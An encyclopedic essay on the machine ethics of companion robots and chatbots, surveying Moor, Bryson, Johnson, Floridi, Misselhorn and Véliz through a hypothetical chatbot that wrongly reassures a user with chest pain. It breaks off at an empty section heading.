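# The ethical obligations of companion agents that are not full moral agents

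## Companion agents and the four kinds of ethical agent

A companion agent is a robot or chatbot designed or used to sustain a personal relationship with someone over repeated interactions. Examples include robot pets and chat programs that talk to the same person every night for a year. These systems comfort, advise and flatter people, and people tell them things they tell nobody else. They are not usually considered moral agents, meaning beings that can act on right and wrong and bear responsibility for what they do. But what a companion says to a lonely or frightened person can do good or harm, so somebody has to work out how it should behave and who is responsible when it behaves badly.

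### From robot seals to general-purpose chatbots

The idea of a companion agent is much older than the current chatbots. In October 2007, computer scientists and social scientists met in Oxford to discuss "artificial companions". *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) reports their discussion. It describes a companion as an intelligent agent, either software or a robot, that stays with its "owner" for long periods and learns their preferences, habits and wishes. The companion chats, informs, entertains, comforts and helps with tasks, and it should make no technical demands on the user.

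The examples at the forum were modest machines, such as Aibo, Sony's robot dog; Paro, a seal-like robot designed to make its owner emotionally attached to it; the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that "dies" of neglect; and Laura, a software fitness adviser. One elderly Japanese woman kissed her talking doll, a Primo Puel, and said how safe she felt with it in the house. The doll could also phone the health authorities if sensors in her rooms detected a change in her routine.

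Since then the class has widened twice. Companion chatbots such as Replika give each user a character of their own to talk to, with no robot body and far more conversation than any doll could manage. Then came general-purpose language models, which companies sell mainly for writing, searching and coding and which some people use as companions anyway. A definition that looked only at what the designer intended would miss this last group, which is why use counts here as well as design. (The statutes that regulate companion chatbots draw the boundary in their own ways.)

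Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 4% use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since Pew asked about companionship by name and Elon counted a much broader set of personal uses. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*, an Arabic newspaper's account of the Elon survey, adds that these people were using models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and that 31% of them call their chatbot a friend. They make up roughly 8% of adult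 internet users, which is much closer to Pew's figures.

### Agents, patients and tools

The philosopher Kenneth Himma, quoted by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, defines a moral agent as one that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. He thinks that this also requires consciousness, and that present systems do not seem to have it.

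A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but can't be blamed for anything. In principle a companion could be in the same position, and people very easily start treating robots as moral patients. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson recalled at the Oxford forum that many well-educated colleagues had told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot that didn't even work. Bryson's explanation is that people mistakenly attribute human identity to the robot and so empathize with it.

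A tool is neither agent nor patient. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, note that nobody can sensibly blame a toaster for catching fire, although its designers may be at fault. If a companion is a tool, every moral question about it is a question about the people who make, sell and use it. Allen and his co-authors accepted that a machine which ignorantly causes harm might be as blameless as the toaster, but they worried that with complex machines this blamelessness does too little to protect the people who get hurt. A machine that has to respond flexibly, out of its designers' sight, needs some way to detect harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly. So they set aside the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asked how to get machines to "act as if they were moral agents".

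Philosophers dispute whether anything short of a moral agent can have obligations of its own. Whatever the answer, finer categories than "tool" and "person" are useful, because those two don't capture the large differences between a talking doll and a language model.

### Moor's four kinds

The most widely used categories of ethical agent come from James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, used "robot" for software as well as hardware.

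An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A more serious one is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders. The impact can also be bad, and it can change while the machine stays the same. Moor imagines a program with the millennium bug. Because it stores years as two digits, it compares dates correctly until 2000 and wrongly afterwards.

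An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into the way it works. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and it checks the balance and often caps the day's withdrawals. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. A machine can also have built-in vice, as when a virus configures a computer to send spam.

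An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what it should do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws (don't harm humans, obey them, protect yourself) before they act. Moor also thought the laws would work badly. Most plans carry some risk, so a robot assistant that took the first law literally might constantly obstruct its owner's plans.

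A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements, and has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people usually attribute to one another. Intentionality is the capacity of a mental state, such as a belief, to be about something. The standard example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents and leave the metaphysical questions open. He argued that a chess program plays well without being aware of anything, and that what matters in ethics may likewise be whether the machine gets the right information and processes it acceptably. He also cautioned, in a point that bears directly on companions, that a woman would be justified in wanting to choose what she eats next even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose for her.

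Tolmeijer and colleagues point out a weakness in Moor's scheme: he never defines a moral agent, and it is debatable whether something like an autopilot is an agent at all. Himma's definition requires an agent to have intentional mental states, which would presumably rule out the watch and the cash machine. The scale still works if one reads it as describing where the ethics lies, whether in a machine's effects, its design, its own processing, or a mind.

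Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classify agents differently, by how much the designers could foresee. They set out the distinction with Iva Smit in *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*. In *operational morality*, the system is simple and its setting limited, so the designers may be able to work out every option it will meet and program a suitable response to each. As a system gains autonomy and becomes sensitive to more of what matters morally, it can act in more ways than the designers could plan for, and it needs *functional morality*, a capacity of its own to assess moral challenges and respond to them. Autonomy and sensitivity can vary separately. Yale Scientific, a student magazine, gives Wallach's examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has just enough autonomy to turn on the furnace.

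### Four companions on Moor's scale

Paro, a robot pet seal, is an ethical-impact agent. Peltu and Wilks repeat an observation by Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with machines, about a woman whose son had abandoned her. The woman stroked the seal, told it that it was sad and that things were tough out there, and in Turkle's view was trying to comfort herself. This is an ethical consequence, which might be good or bad. But apart from its reactions to touch and sound, the seal would respond the same way to a contented visitor as to a woman in despair. No doubt its makers also took care that it wouldn't injure anyone, which gives it a little implicit ethics as a product, but its conduct as a companion has practically none.

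A scripted reminder robot is an implicit ethical agent. Suppose it announces each morning that it is time for the patient's heart tablets, repeats the reminder after ten minutes and then phones her daughter. Its designer considered the danger of a missed dose and how long to wait, and fixed the answers in the script. The Primo Puel's phone call to the health authorities works in the same way. The robot has no representation of health or of the patient's right to refuse, so it will keep announcing the tablets even if her doctor has stopped them. This is operational morality, and its quality depends on how well the designer foresaw such situations.

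A care robot might have coded principles, such as a duty to prevent harm and a duty to respect the patient's decisions, and a method for weighing them against each other. When the patient refuses her tablet, the robot estimates how much harm a missed dose would do, weighs that against her refusal, and then either drops the matter or calls someone. This robot is an explicit ethical agent because ethical considerations are part of its own processing and determine what it does. It qualifies even if it works only in a very narrow field, though it can be a poor ethical agent if the weights are wrong. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argued for building ethics into machines because neglecting the ethical side of what machines do could have serious repercussions.

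The language-model companion is hard to classify. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues from a very large body of text, and its developer then trains it further to give replies that people judge better. As a companion, it certainly has ethical impact. It is also an implicit ethical agent if the provider, the company that runs it, has trained it to avoid some replies or added a crisis protocol, a procedure for when a user appears to be at risk of self-harm or other serious danger.

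It is harder to say whether a companion agent is also an explicit ethical agent. When asked whether to tell a sister that her husband is unfaithful, it will typically set out the claims of honesty and loyalty, consider who might be hurt and suggest a course of action. This appears to be what Moor described. An earlier version of his argument, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), is even less demanding, since it says an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural net. He thought the most serious objection was that computers lack common-sense knowledge, but that objection is much weaker against systems that can discuss almost any domestic situation.

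Tolmeijer and colleagues, however, describe explicit agents as machines whose normative premises an observer can find directly in their programming or reasoning. Nobody can point to a line in a language model that ranks honesty above comfort. The model can write out such a ranking on request, but a system that has learned from human moral talk would do so whether or not the ranking affected its next reply. The same companion may praise candour in one conversation and flatter its user in another.

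This also weakens the test Moor preferred. He proposed judging a robot's ethical competence mainly by the justifications it gives, and calling it competent in an area if they are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. The care robot could justify a decision by reporting the duties and weights that produced it, but a language model's justification is more generated text, and these systems are best at producing persuasive text. Observing what the companion does over many conversations would be better evidence than asking it to justify its decisions.

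Moor wrote in 2007 that one agent can be of more than one kind, and that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. A companion agent seems most fairly described as an implicit ethical agent that behaves like an explicit one in some conversations but not reliably in others. Its fluent talk about feelings is not evidence of the consciousness and free will that would make it a full ethical agent.

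Wallach and Allen's distinction makes the language model easier to describe but no more reassuring. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach says that any system likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate will need some explicit method of evaluating what to do. Open conversation with a stranger is full of such circumstances, so a companion needs functional morality, though it may not have any. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will reach full moral competence but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. A companion's work depends mostly on that sensitivity, because it talks with people in private, often when they are upset.

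### What to ask about a companion, and when

Yorick Wilks, who organised the Oxford forum, later sorted the ethical questions about companions into three groups. Wilks and Jasiewicz restate them in *CALONIS*, which describes a prototype companion for a brain-injured veteran with severe memory problems. One group concerns how people should treat a companion. Another concerns its design, and which values, if any, its interactions should serve. The third concerns the decisions the companion itself makes with a user, such as what to pass on to a carer.

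Wilks and Jasiewicz concede that the groups are not fully independent, and their own trial shows why. They began with a hidden person supplying the companion's words, a common way of testing a system before it is built. The veteran, who thought he was talking to a machine, responded far better than he did when a person openly said the same things to him. Whether the "machine" should then have told him it was a person is a decision within the conversation, but the answer depends on how he would treat it afterwards, and the designers had created the problem. The subject here is the design values and the companion's own decisions, since both concern what users are owed. What people owe to companions is a question about moral patients, and is relevant here only where it affects the user.

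Both kinds of question come up at particular points in a relationship, and their order matters because early choices limit later ones.

1. **Design.** Someone decides what the companion is for. The Oxford participants imagined a supermarket giving away simple companions to chat about shopping with lonely customers, and in that case much of the harm would be in place before anybody switched one on.
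2. **First contact.** The user forms a belief about what she is talking to, and the companion's opening words can correct that belief or feed it.
3. **Ordinary conversation.** Here the stakes of any single reply are low and the replies add up. Will Lowe, writing for the forum, liked the idea of a companion that makes its owner finish the antibiotics, but he warned that one which always puts the long term first, or works from outdated information, could make that person's life less spontaneous and poorer.
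4. **Emergencies and confidences.** A companion that misreads a mood may call an emergency service for nothing, or fail to call one when it should. The intimate knowledge that makes it useful at such a moment is also knowledge that relatives, doctors or the police may want.
5. **Ending or alteration.** The user leaves, or the provider changes the companion's character or withdraws it altogether. In the Elon survey, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports, 37% of the people who use AI for social and emotional purposes agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it.

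## Can a system that is not a moral agent have obligations?

Suppose a woman who is having a heart attack tells her companion chatbot late one evening that her chest has hurt since supper. She has talked to it every night for a year. She lives alone and doesn't want to make a fuss. The chatbot replies that the pain is probably indigestion after a stressful day and can wait until morning, so she goes to bed.

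Most people would say that the companion ought to have told her to call an ambulance. But if the companion isn't a moral agent, it is unclear what "ought" means here. The claim might be a loose way of saying that the company ought to have built the companion better, or it might be literally true of the companion. Philosophers have defended both answers, and several in between.

### Three claims in one sentence

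"The companion ought to have told her to call an ambulance" can mean simply that its reply fell short of a standard of conduct, which is a criterion for judging whether behaviour is acceptable, regardless of who is answerable for meeting it. Unexplained chest pain calls for urgent help, so a reply that advises otherwise is a bad one. This kind of claim can also apply to things that aren't agents. A leaflet doesn't understand anything, but one in a box of heart tablets ought to list the warning signs. If it advised patients with chest pain to wait until morning, it would be dangerous, and pharmacists should stop handing it out.

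The sentence can also mean that somebody owed her that advice. This kind of duty is to a particular person, who can complain that she was wronged if she doesn't get what she was owed. It also needs a duty-bearer, the person or organisation that owes it. A family whose smoke alarm doesn't go off in a fire may have a complaint against the manufacturer or the landlord, but not against the alarm.

The sentence can also mean that someone is to blame. But a person who breaks a duty isn't to blame if they have a good excuse. A nurse on a telephone helpline owes her callers sound advice. If she says something senseless about chest pain because she is having a stroke, she hasn't given the caller the advice she owed, but nobody would blame her.

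In healthy adults, moral judgement, responsibility and being subject to moral standards usually go together. Brey (2014) finds that definitions of a moral agent tend to include all three, the last as other people's expectation that the agent will meet moral standards. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* goes further and treats the links between them as true by definition. On that account, anything whose behaviour falls under moral standards has moral duties and is accountable under those standards. This works for people, but a patient leaflet falls under a standard that exists to protect patients, and it has no duties and is not accountable to anyone. One possible reply is that the standard is a moral one only for whoever printed the leaflet. Much of the dispute about companion agents is over whether the same reply works for a machine that can hold a conversation.

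### Companions as property

The simplest view is that a companion has no duties because it is somebody's property. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), a chapter that grew out of the Oxford forum on artificial companions, sets out this view. It defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a program that listens and talks. People design, make, own and run robots. They determine a robot's goals and behaviour, either directly or by choosing how it will acquire its intelligence, so both always result from human decisions, however indirectly.

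When Bryson described robots as slaves, she meant "servants you own", but the word caused her trouble. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so she thought she was plainly asserting that robots aren't human. She argued that people have an obligation not to build robots to which they would have obligations.

Bryson assigns fault for damage done by a robot as we ordinarily do for tools. The operator is usually at fault, but the manufacturer may be if the tool was badly made. She compares blaming the robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, as "bad apples". Some of the privates may have been culpable, but she holds the chain of command that created their environment ultimately responsible.

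Her most persuasive example is a more ordinary one, an unstaffed railway station. It usually works well, and may even sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station with staff would. But when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport. Automation has lowered the standard the company is held to, from what a reasonable human could do to what a machine can do, and the company also chose how much to spend on the machine. The same could happen when a chatbot user has chest pain. If a firm employed people to sit up with lonely customers at night, anyone would expect those employees to recognise a possible heart attack. A firm that uses a chatbot shouldn't be held to a lower standard because it bought a cheap one.

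On Bryson's view, the reply was bad, but the companion owed the woman nothing, and the duty fell on people. It is a little awkward to say which people, because the "operator" in Bryson's rule is whoever uses the tool, and here that is the woman herself. If a man cuts his hand with a saw that works properly, the fault is probably his. But the companion's maker sold it as a friend to confide in, so it would be perverse to say that the woman misused it by believing it.

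Bryson has an answer, because she places strict duties on builders. Builders should avoid making robots human-like if they can, give owners access to the program underneath the social interface, and make sure the public understands that robots are machines. A companion designed to talk like a worried friend probably breaks these rules, so its maker had already failed the woman before anyone mentioned chest pain.

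In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott argues that "robots are tools" is easy to accept, but "robots are just tools" is a much stronger claim because it denies that robots could also belong to another category, such as companion. This is a fair point about categories, but Bryson could accept that companions are a special kind of product, with dangers that saws don't have. She would only need to deny that the product itself has duties.

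### Moral entities that are not moral agents

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson argued that computers are moral entities, meaning that their behaviour is open to moral judgement even though they are not moral agents. She thought the debate had limited people to saying either that computers are moral agents or that they have no moral character at all. On her view, treating a companion as a tool like any other and considering only the people responsible for it would overlook the companion's own moral character.

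She begins with the conditions that philosophers of action usually set for behaviour to count as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal mental state made up of beliefs, desires and the like, including an intending to act.
2. There is an outward event, as when the agent moves.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

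The companion's reply meets all but one of these conditions. Words appear on a screen, the program's internal states cause them, the woman goes to bed because of them, and she comes to harm. The missing condition is the mental state, above all an intention to act. Johnson illustrates this with John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, while Jack, who also has a gun at hand, doesn't. The difference is that John formed an intention, and Johnson thinks John's freedom lies in forming it. She admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality makes no sense without it.

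Someone might answer that systems that learn are also unpredictable, and so perhaps free in their own way. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether their unpredictability is of the morally relevant kind. This seems right, but it would also mean that nobody can know whether her conclusion, that computers "can never be" moral agents, is true.

The more useful part of Johnson's argument is about what designers put into a machine. A landmine is "poised" to explode under enough weight. If it kills a child years after the war, neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended that death, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. This makes it different from a falling rock. Johnson concludes that whenever a computer does something, the designer, the system and the user all need to be evaluated. She extends this to a program that spreads a computer worm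 and learns better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but in her view that means only that they are taking a risk.

A companion whose developers trained it to soothe anxious people is disposed to soothe them whatever they are anxious about. On Johnson's account, we can call this disposition morally worse than that of a companion that stops soothing when a symptom sounds dangerous, without assuming that either machine intends anything. Johnson would presumably agree with Bryson that duty and blame fall on people. The user's worried question helps explain the reply, but asking it does not make the reply the user's fault.

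### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, gave up the requirement of a mind altogether. They argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call the subject "mind-less morality". They set three criteria for being an agent:

- **Interactivity** is the ability to respond to a stimulus by changing state. A companion does this with every message it receives.
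- **Autonomy** is the ability to change state without a stimulus. A chatbot that only answers doesn't obviously have it, but one that sends a good-morning message unprompted seems to.
- **Adaptability** is the ability to change the rules by which its state changes. A companion that has gradually picked up how this woman likes to be spoken to appears to have changed its rules. An engineer looking only at the underlying model, which may stay fixed between updates, would see no change at all.

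The woman and the engineer can both be right, because they are describing the companion at different levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer chooses to consider, and Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent always depends on that choice. In their account, morality is a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold requires the companion to tell anyone who reports unexplained chest pain that they need urgent help, the companion became evil when it sent its reply. The verdict is severe, since the companion may have handled thousands of other conversations well, but "evil" here does not imply malice.

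It also carries no suggestion of blame. This depends on Floridi and Sanders's distinction between moral accountability and moral responsibility, which Véliz (2021) quotes in *Moral zombies*. In their view, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it, but is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The companion was the source of the bad advice but had no intentions, so it is accountable but not responsible.

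This view is useful in practice. Suppose a companion begins to play down physical symptoms after an update, though no engineer intended it. A safety team can identify the companion as the source of the harm and withdraw it at once, before anyone has worked out who was careless. Floridi and Sanders apply the same idea to animals and organisations, and people often say that a hospital did wrong without having a particular doctor in mind.

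Véliz thinks that the distinction leaves the word "accountable" without meaning. Accountable beings can answer to others for what they do, and in her view it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent without also evaluating it as responsible. She adds that acting independently of people shows nothing about agency, since tornadoes do it too. The comparison is imperfect because a tornado can't adapt by rewriting the rules of its own behaviour, but it is hard to see why adaptability should turn a source of harm into a moral agent. Johnson objects to the levels of abstraction themselves. She thinks that those separating the machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to the question. An observer who looked only at the messages on the woman's screen would miss the developers' choice to train the system for comfort.

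The theory also doesn't help the woman much. It sets a standard that the companion can violate, but knowing that the bad advice came from the companion doesn't tell her who owed her better advice.

### Agency as information processing

Floridi and Sanders require very little of a moral agent. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, requires more, but not a mind. She treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how intelligent a system is and how independently it operates. Even a chess program is a limited agent, since it picks out the information relevant to the game, works out the legal moves and chooses the most promising one.

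The obvious objection is that the programmers really make the decisions. Misselhorn answers that the program plays far better than they do, and that they can't predict or control which move it chooses in a particular game. She concedes that this is a point about what people can know, because the software does determine the move. But she thinks the same could be true of human beings. Even if the laws of nature determined everything people did, nobody could currently predict it, and she thinks determinism would not be a reason to stop calling people agents.

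A moral agent in her functional sense does for morality what the chess program does for chess. It has to recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation as such, process them, and respond appropriately because of that processing. She places it between Kant's prudent merchant, whose self-interest happens to coincide with his duty, and Kant's person who does the right thing because it is a duty. Unlike the merchant, a functional moral agent acts as it does because it applies a moral norm, but it has no will and no inclinations to overcome. One of her examples, which she considers a basic form of functional moral agency, is a chatbot that is supposed to recognise when someone is in a mental crisis and offer help.

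Misselhorn's verdict on the chest pain would therefore depend on how the companion produced its reply. One companion might check the message against a list of emergency phrases that doesn't include "my chest hurts", find no match, and send a stock reassurance. Another might register a possible emergency, weigh it against the woman's wish not to make a fuss, give her wish too much weight, and send exactly the same words. On Misselhorn's criteria, only the second companion would have made something like a moral mistake.

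It is hard to tell which of these happened in a language model, because nobody can read its priorities from its code. But a tester could gather evidence by changing details that matter, such as whether the pain has spread to her arm, and details that don't, such as how politely she writes. If the advice depends on her politeness, the companion is not processing the morally relevant features of her situation, even if it writes warmly about caring for her.

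Even a companion that passed such a test would not be to blame for its mistakes. Misselhorn says that artificial systems lack the consciousness, free will and intentionality that responsibility requires, and she considers agency without responsibility the central feature of AI. She also says that their moral agency depends on people. If humans died out while the crisis chatbot kept running, it would stop being a moral agent because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its display, though the last surviving human would still have been one. It is difficult to see how the companion could owe the woman anything if it is a moral agent only because people interpret it as one.

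Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, asks whether anyone could hold a language model responsible, using a test from Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agency. To be responsible, an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai allows that one could argue that a language model meets all three conditions, but is most doubtful about control. A system might represent one action as better than another but have no power to take it.

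A chatbot can't drive anyone to hospital, but most of the harm in the chest-pain case came from words, which a chatbot does produce. So the doubt about control has less force here than it would if preventing the harm took physical action or money. Dai also describes a more demanding idea of agency, in which an agent makes decisions according to its own internal desires. The language model isn't an agent in that sense, and Dai prefers to treat AI as the outcome of political processes in which people with conflicting goals decide what to build.

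### Is there a bright line?

Like Moor, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, Misselhorn assumes that something can be a moral agent in a weaker sense than a human being is. Moor knew that some people would prefer a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything else, and he discussed two arguments for it. One is that only full ethical agents are agents at all, and the other is that no machine could have the features that a full ethical agent needs.

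Moor rejected both arguments. In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) agrees with Moor that a moral machine is possible, but thinks it would have to be a full moral agent. On this view, Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. They only model moral behaviour, or are things that people can use in morally charged ways.

There are good reasons for this view. An actor who plays a doctor isn't practising medicine, even to a small degree. If Wandmacher is right, the companion's reply had the form of advice and the woman took it as advice, but nobody was advising her.

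Moor's comparison with chess suggests an answer. A program may only model a chess player, but anyone who loses to it has really lost. Imitating some activities amounts to doing them, and this seems partly true of moral conduct. A message telling the woman to call an ambulance could save her life whether or not anybody meant it. But imitating concern for her isn't the same as caring what happens to her, and a system that acts as if it owes her something probably doesn't owe her anything. So the bright line is plausible for duty and blame. It doesn't affect whether the reply met the standard, so someone who believes in the line can still call the companion's advice appalling.

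### Moral zombies

Véliz's argument that moral agency requires experience starts from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends just as people do, without ever feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz concludes that it could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in this respect.

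Véliz argues, roughly, that a moral agent must be able to answer for what it does, and so must be able to respond to reasons as reasons. Something is a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent, and nothing matters to a being that can't feel. When a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it, Véliz says, her difficulty is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. The robot has no desire to relieve her and no idea what aching arms are like. Similarly, an algorithm that finds poor people to target with advertisements for worthless colleges can't wonder whether this is wrong and look for more ethical work.

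Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are a single category, because nothing without feeling could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. The companion has never been in pain or afraid of dying, so it didn't understand what the woman was telling it. Véliz would look for who is to blame among the people who designed, programmed, commissioned, implemented or were supposed to supervise it.

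Véliz takes feeling to be necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. This is her reply to the objection that psychopaths can feel pain, yet some philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. Psychopaths can also be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments well while having no moral convictions. This helps her case because it suggests that fluent moral talk is poor evidence of moral understanding, in people as well as in chatbots.

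A more serious objection is that a companion that always behaved as a good person would behave has everything that matters. Véliz doubts that anybody will build one, because machines follow proxies instead of moral reasons. A programmer might tell an algorithm never to make people cry, which would work well until a child needed a vaccination. Similarly, a rule against upsetting the user would serve a companion well on most evenings, but on the evening of the chest pain, the kind thing was to frighten her.

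Parts of this reply are less convincing now than in 2021, when Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that one can only program it. A user can now tell a language-model companion that her father died of a heart attack at her age, and its advice may well change. Such a model also does not work from a list of rules and exceptions that somebody wrote. Véliz could say that the father's death was just one more input and that the model still cares about nothing. That may be true, but the argument then depends on what happens inside the model rather than on any failure the user could notice.

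Her other reply is that if people wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, the humans responsible will escape blame and grow reckless. Punishing a robot would be only for show, since it values nothing that anyone could take away. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a companion a moral agent, but it doesn't show that the description is false. The argument also has less force against Misselhorn, who says the companion can be an agent in a functional sense but bears no responsibility.

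The woman needed her companion to recognise a dangerous symptom, not to understand pain. A tired nurse can recognise one without feeling anything in particular. Véliz can accept this, since she requires the capacity to feel, not a feeling on every occasion. But the example suggests that moral understanding matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding what a companion must be able to do.

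### The guide dog

Trained dogs seem to fall between tools and people. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, discusses the philosopher John Sullins's comparison of guide dogs to autonomous robots. People have bred dogs for human purposes for so long that one could call them a technology. When a guide dog works well, people praise the dog as well as the trainer, and perhaps autonomous robots deserve a share of the credit in the same way.

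Balogh rejects the comparison between dogs and machines because a dog has dispositions before any training, and the trainer has to work with them, whereas people engineer a machine's nature from the start. She answers the objection that some machines learn by citing Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who argue that such machines still depend heavily on human designers to set them up and human trainers to teach them.

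This difference is probably less important than she thinks. A company that builds its companion on an existing language model is in a position rather like the trainer's, because the model comes with dispositions that it learned from human writing and that nobody chose one by one. Having a nature of its own also doesn't make something responsible, since even a wasp has one.

People may not really hold dogs responsible for what they do. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that people put down an aggressive dog to keep others safe, for the same reason that they would scrap a car that is no longer roadworthy. Similarly, if a guide dog leads its owner into the road, it has failed by the standards of its work, and the school will retrain or retire it and ask what went wrong. The school owed the owner a reliable dog, and nobody supposes that the dog had that obligation. The comparison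 with dogs therefore illustrates how demanding standards can apply to something that has no duties and deserves no blame, but it doesn't show that companion agents share in responsibility.

The dog also differs from the companion in ways that Balogh doesn't dwell on. It can suffer, which limits what people may do to it in the name of safety, and it can't talk. The companion told the woman that she had probably had a stressful day and that this explained the pain. People rely on explanations like that from one another, and a dog couldn't have given her one. If anything, the companion's ability to give such explanations is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than a dog.

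### Facts, words and decisions

Everyone in this debate can agree that the woman got terrible advice, and none of them would blame the companion for it. Some of their remaining disagreements are factual. One is whether a companion feels anything. Perhaps nobody will ever settle that, and Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say that it does. Another is whether the companion's reply came from processing the morally relevant features of the situation, which is easier to investigate.

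Bryson and Véliz both expect that calling machines moral agents will help people escape responsibility. This is plausible, but they argue from comparisons and incentives. An experiment could test it by telling two groups the story of the chest pain, with the companion described as an agent to one group and as a product to the other. Both groups would then be asked how much compensation the company should pay.

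Other disagreements are mostly about words. The companion is accountable for the advice if "accountable" means "is the source of", but not if it means "can answer to others", and Véliz and her opponents could accept both statements. "Obligation" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who says that companions have an obligation to recommend an ambulance may mean only that the companions' behaviour must meet this standard, and Bryson has no reason to object to that. If they mean that the companion itself owed the woman something, Bryson, Johnson and Véliz would all disagree, and Misselhorn's account of functional agency doesn't clearly support the claim.

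Véliz reports that Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, tired of the conceptual confusion, would stop asking whether autonomous systems are truly moral agents. She disagrees, because people need to know whom to hold to account. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson suggests an approach that takes account of both concerns. Societies construct their ethical systems as well as their machines, so people have to decide whether it would be good to call AI a moral agent, rather than simply discover whether it ought to count as one. On that approach, "obligation" is a poor word for the standard that a companion must meet, because listeners will naturally assume that the companion is the one that owes something and may stop looking for whoever really does. Bryson found with "slaves" that an author can't control how people will hear a loaded word.

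Recent work on companions also covers what people might owe them. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that we cannot prove a machine is conscious, and that moral consideration should depend instead on the relationships people form with it. This view of companions is much more generous than Bryson's. But the measures they propose, such as assessing a companion's effects on relationships, are still tasks for the people who build and regulate these systems.

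The clearest description of the case of the woman with chest pain is that the companion's reply had to meet a standard, and the provider owed it to her to take proper care that it did. If the provider tested the companion thoroughly and it still gave that reply, the provider may have a good excuse. The advice would still have been unacceptable, and the provider would still have to fix the companion before someone else asked the same question.

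## Building ethical judgement into a companion

A provider can build an ethical standard into its companion in several ways. It can impose fixed constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever the circumstances. It can write principles for the companion to apply to each new situation. Or it can train the companion on examples of good and bad conduct, perhaps together with written norms.

Constraints, principles and learned examples could each work, to some extent, in a robot that reminds people to take their tablets. A constraint might forbid the robot to make a patient feel guilty, even if guilt would get her to take the tablet. A principle might require it to weigh the patient's health against her right to refuse. Its makers might also show it thousands of conversations between patients and good nurses and let it learn the pattern. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* describes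 coding a moral theory directly as a top-down approach and generalising from many concrete cases as a bottom-up one. Hybrid systems, which Wallach and Allen thought the most promising, combine the two.

Constraints are the easiest to check, but they leave most decisions open. A robot forbidden to make anyone feel guilty still has to decide whether to repeat a reminder, drop the subject or phone the doctor.

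### Should the robot tell the nurse?

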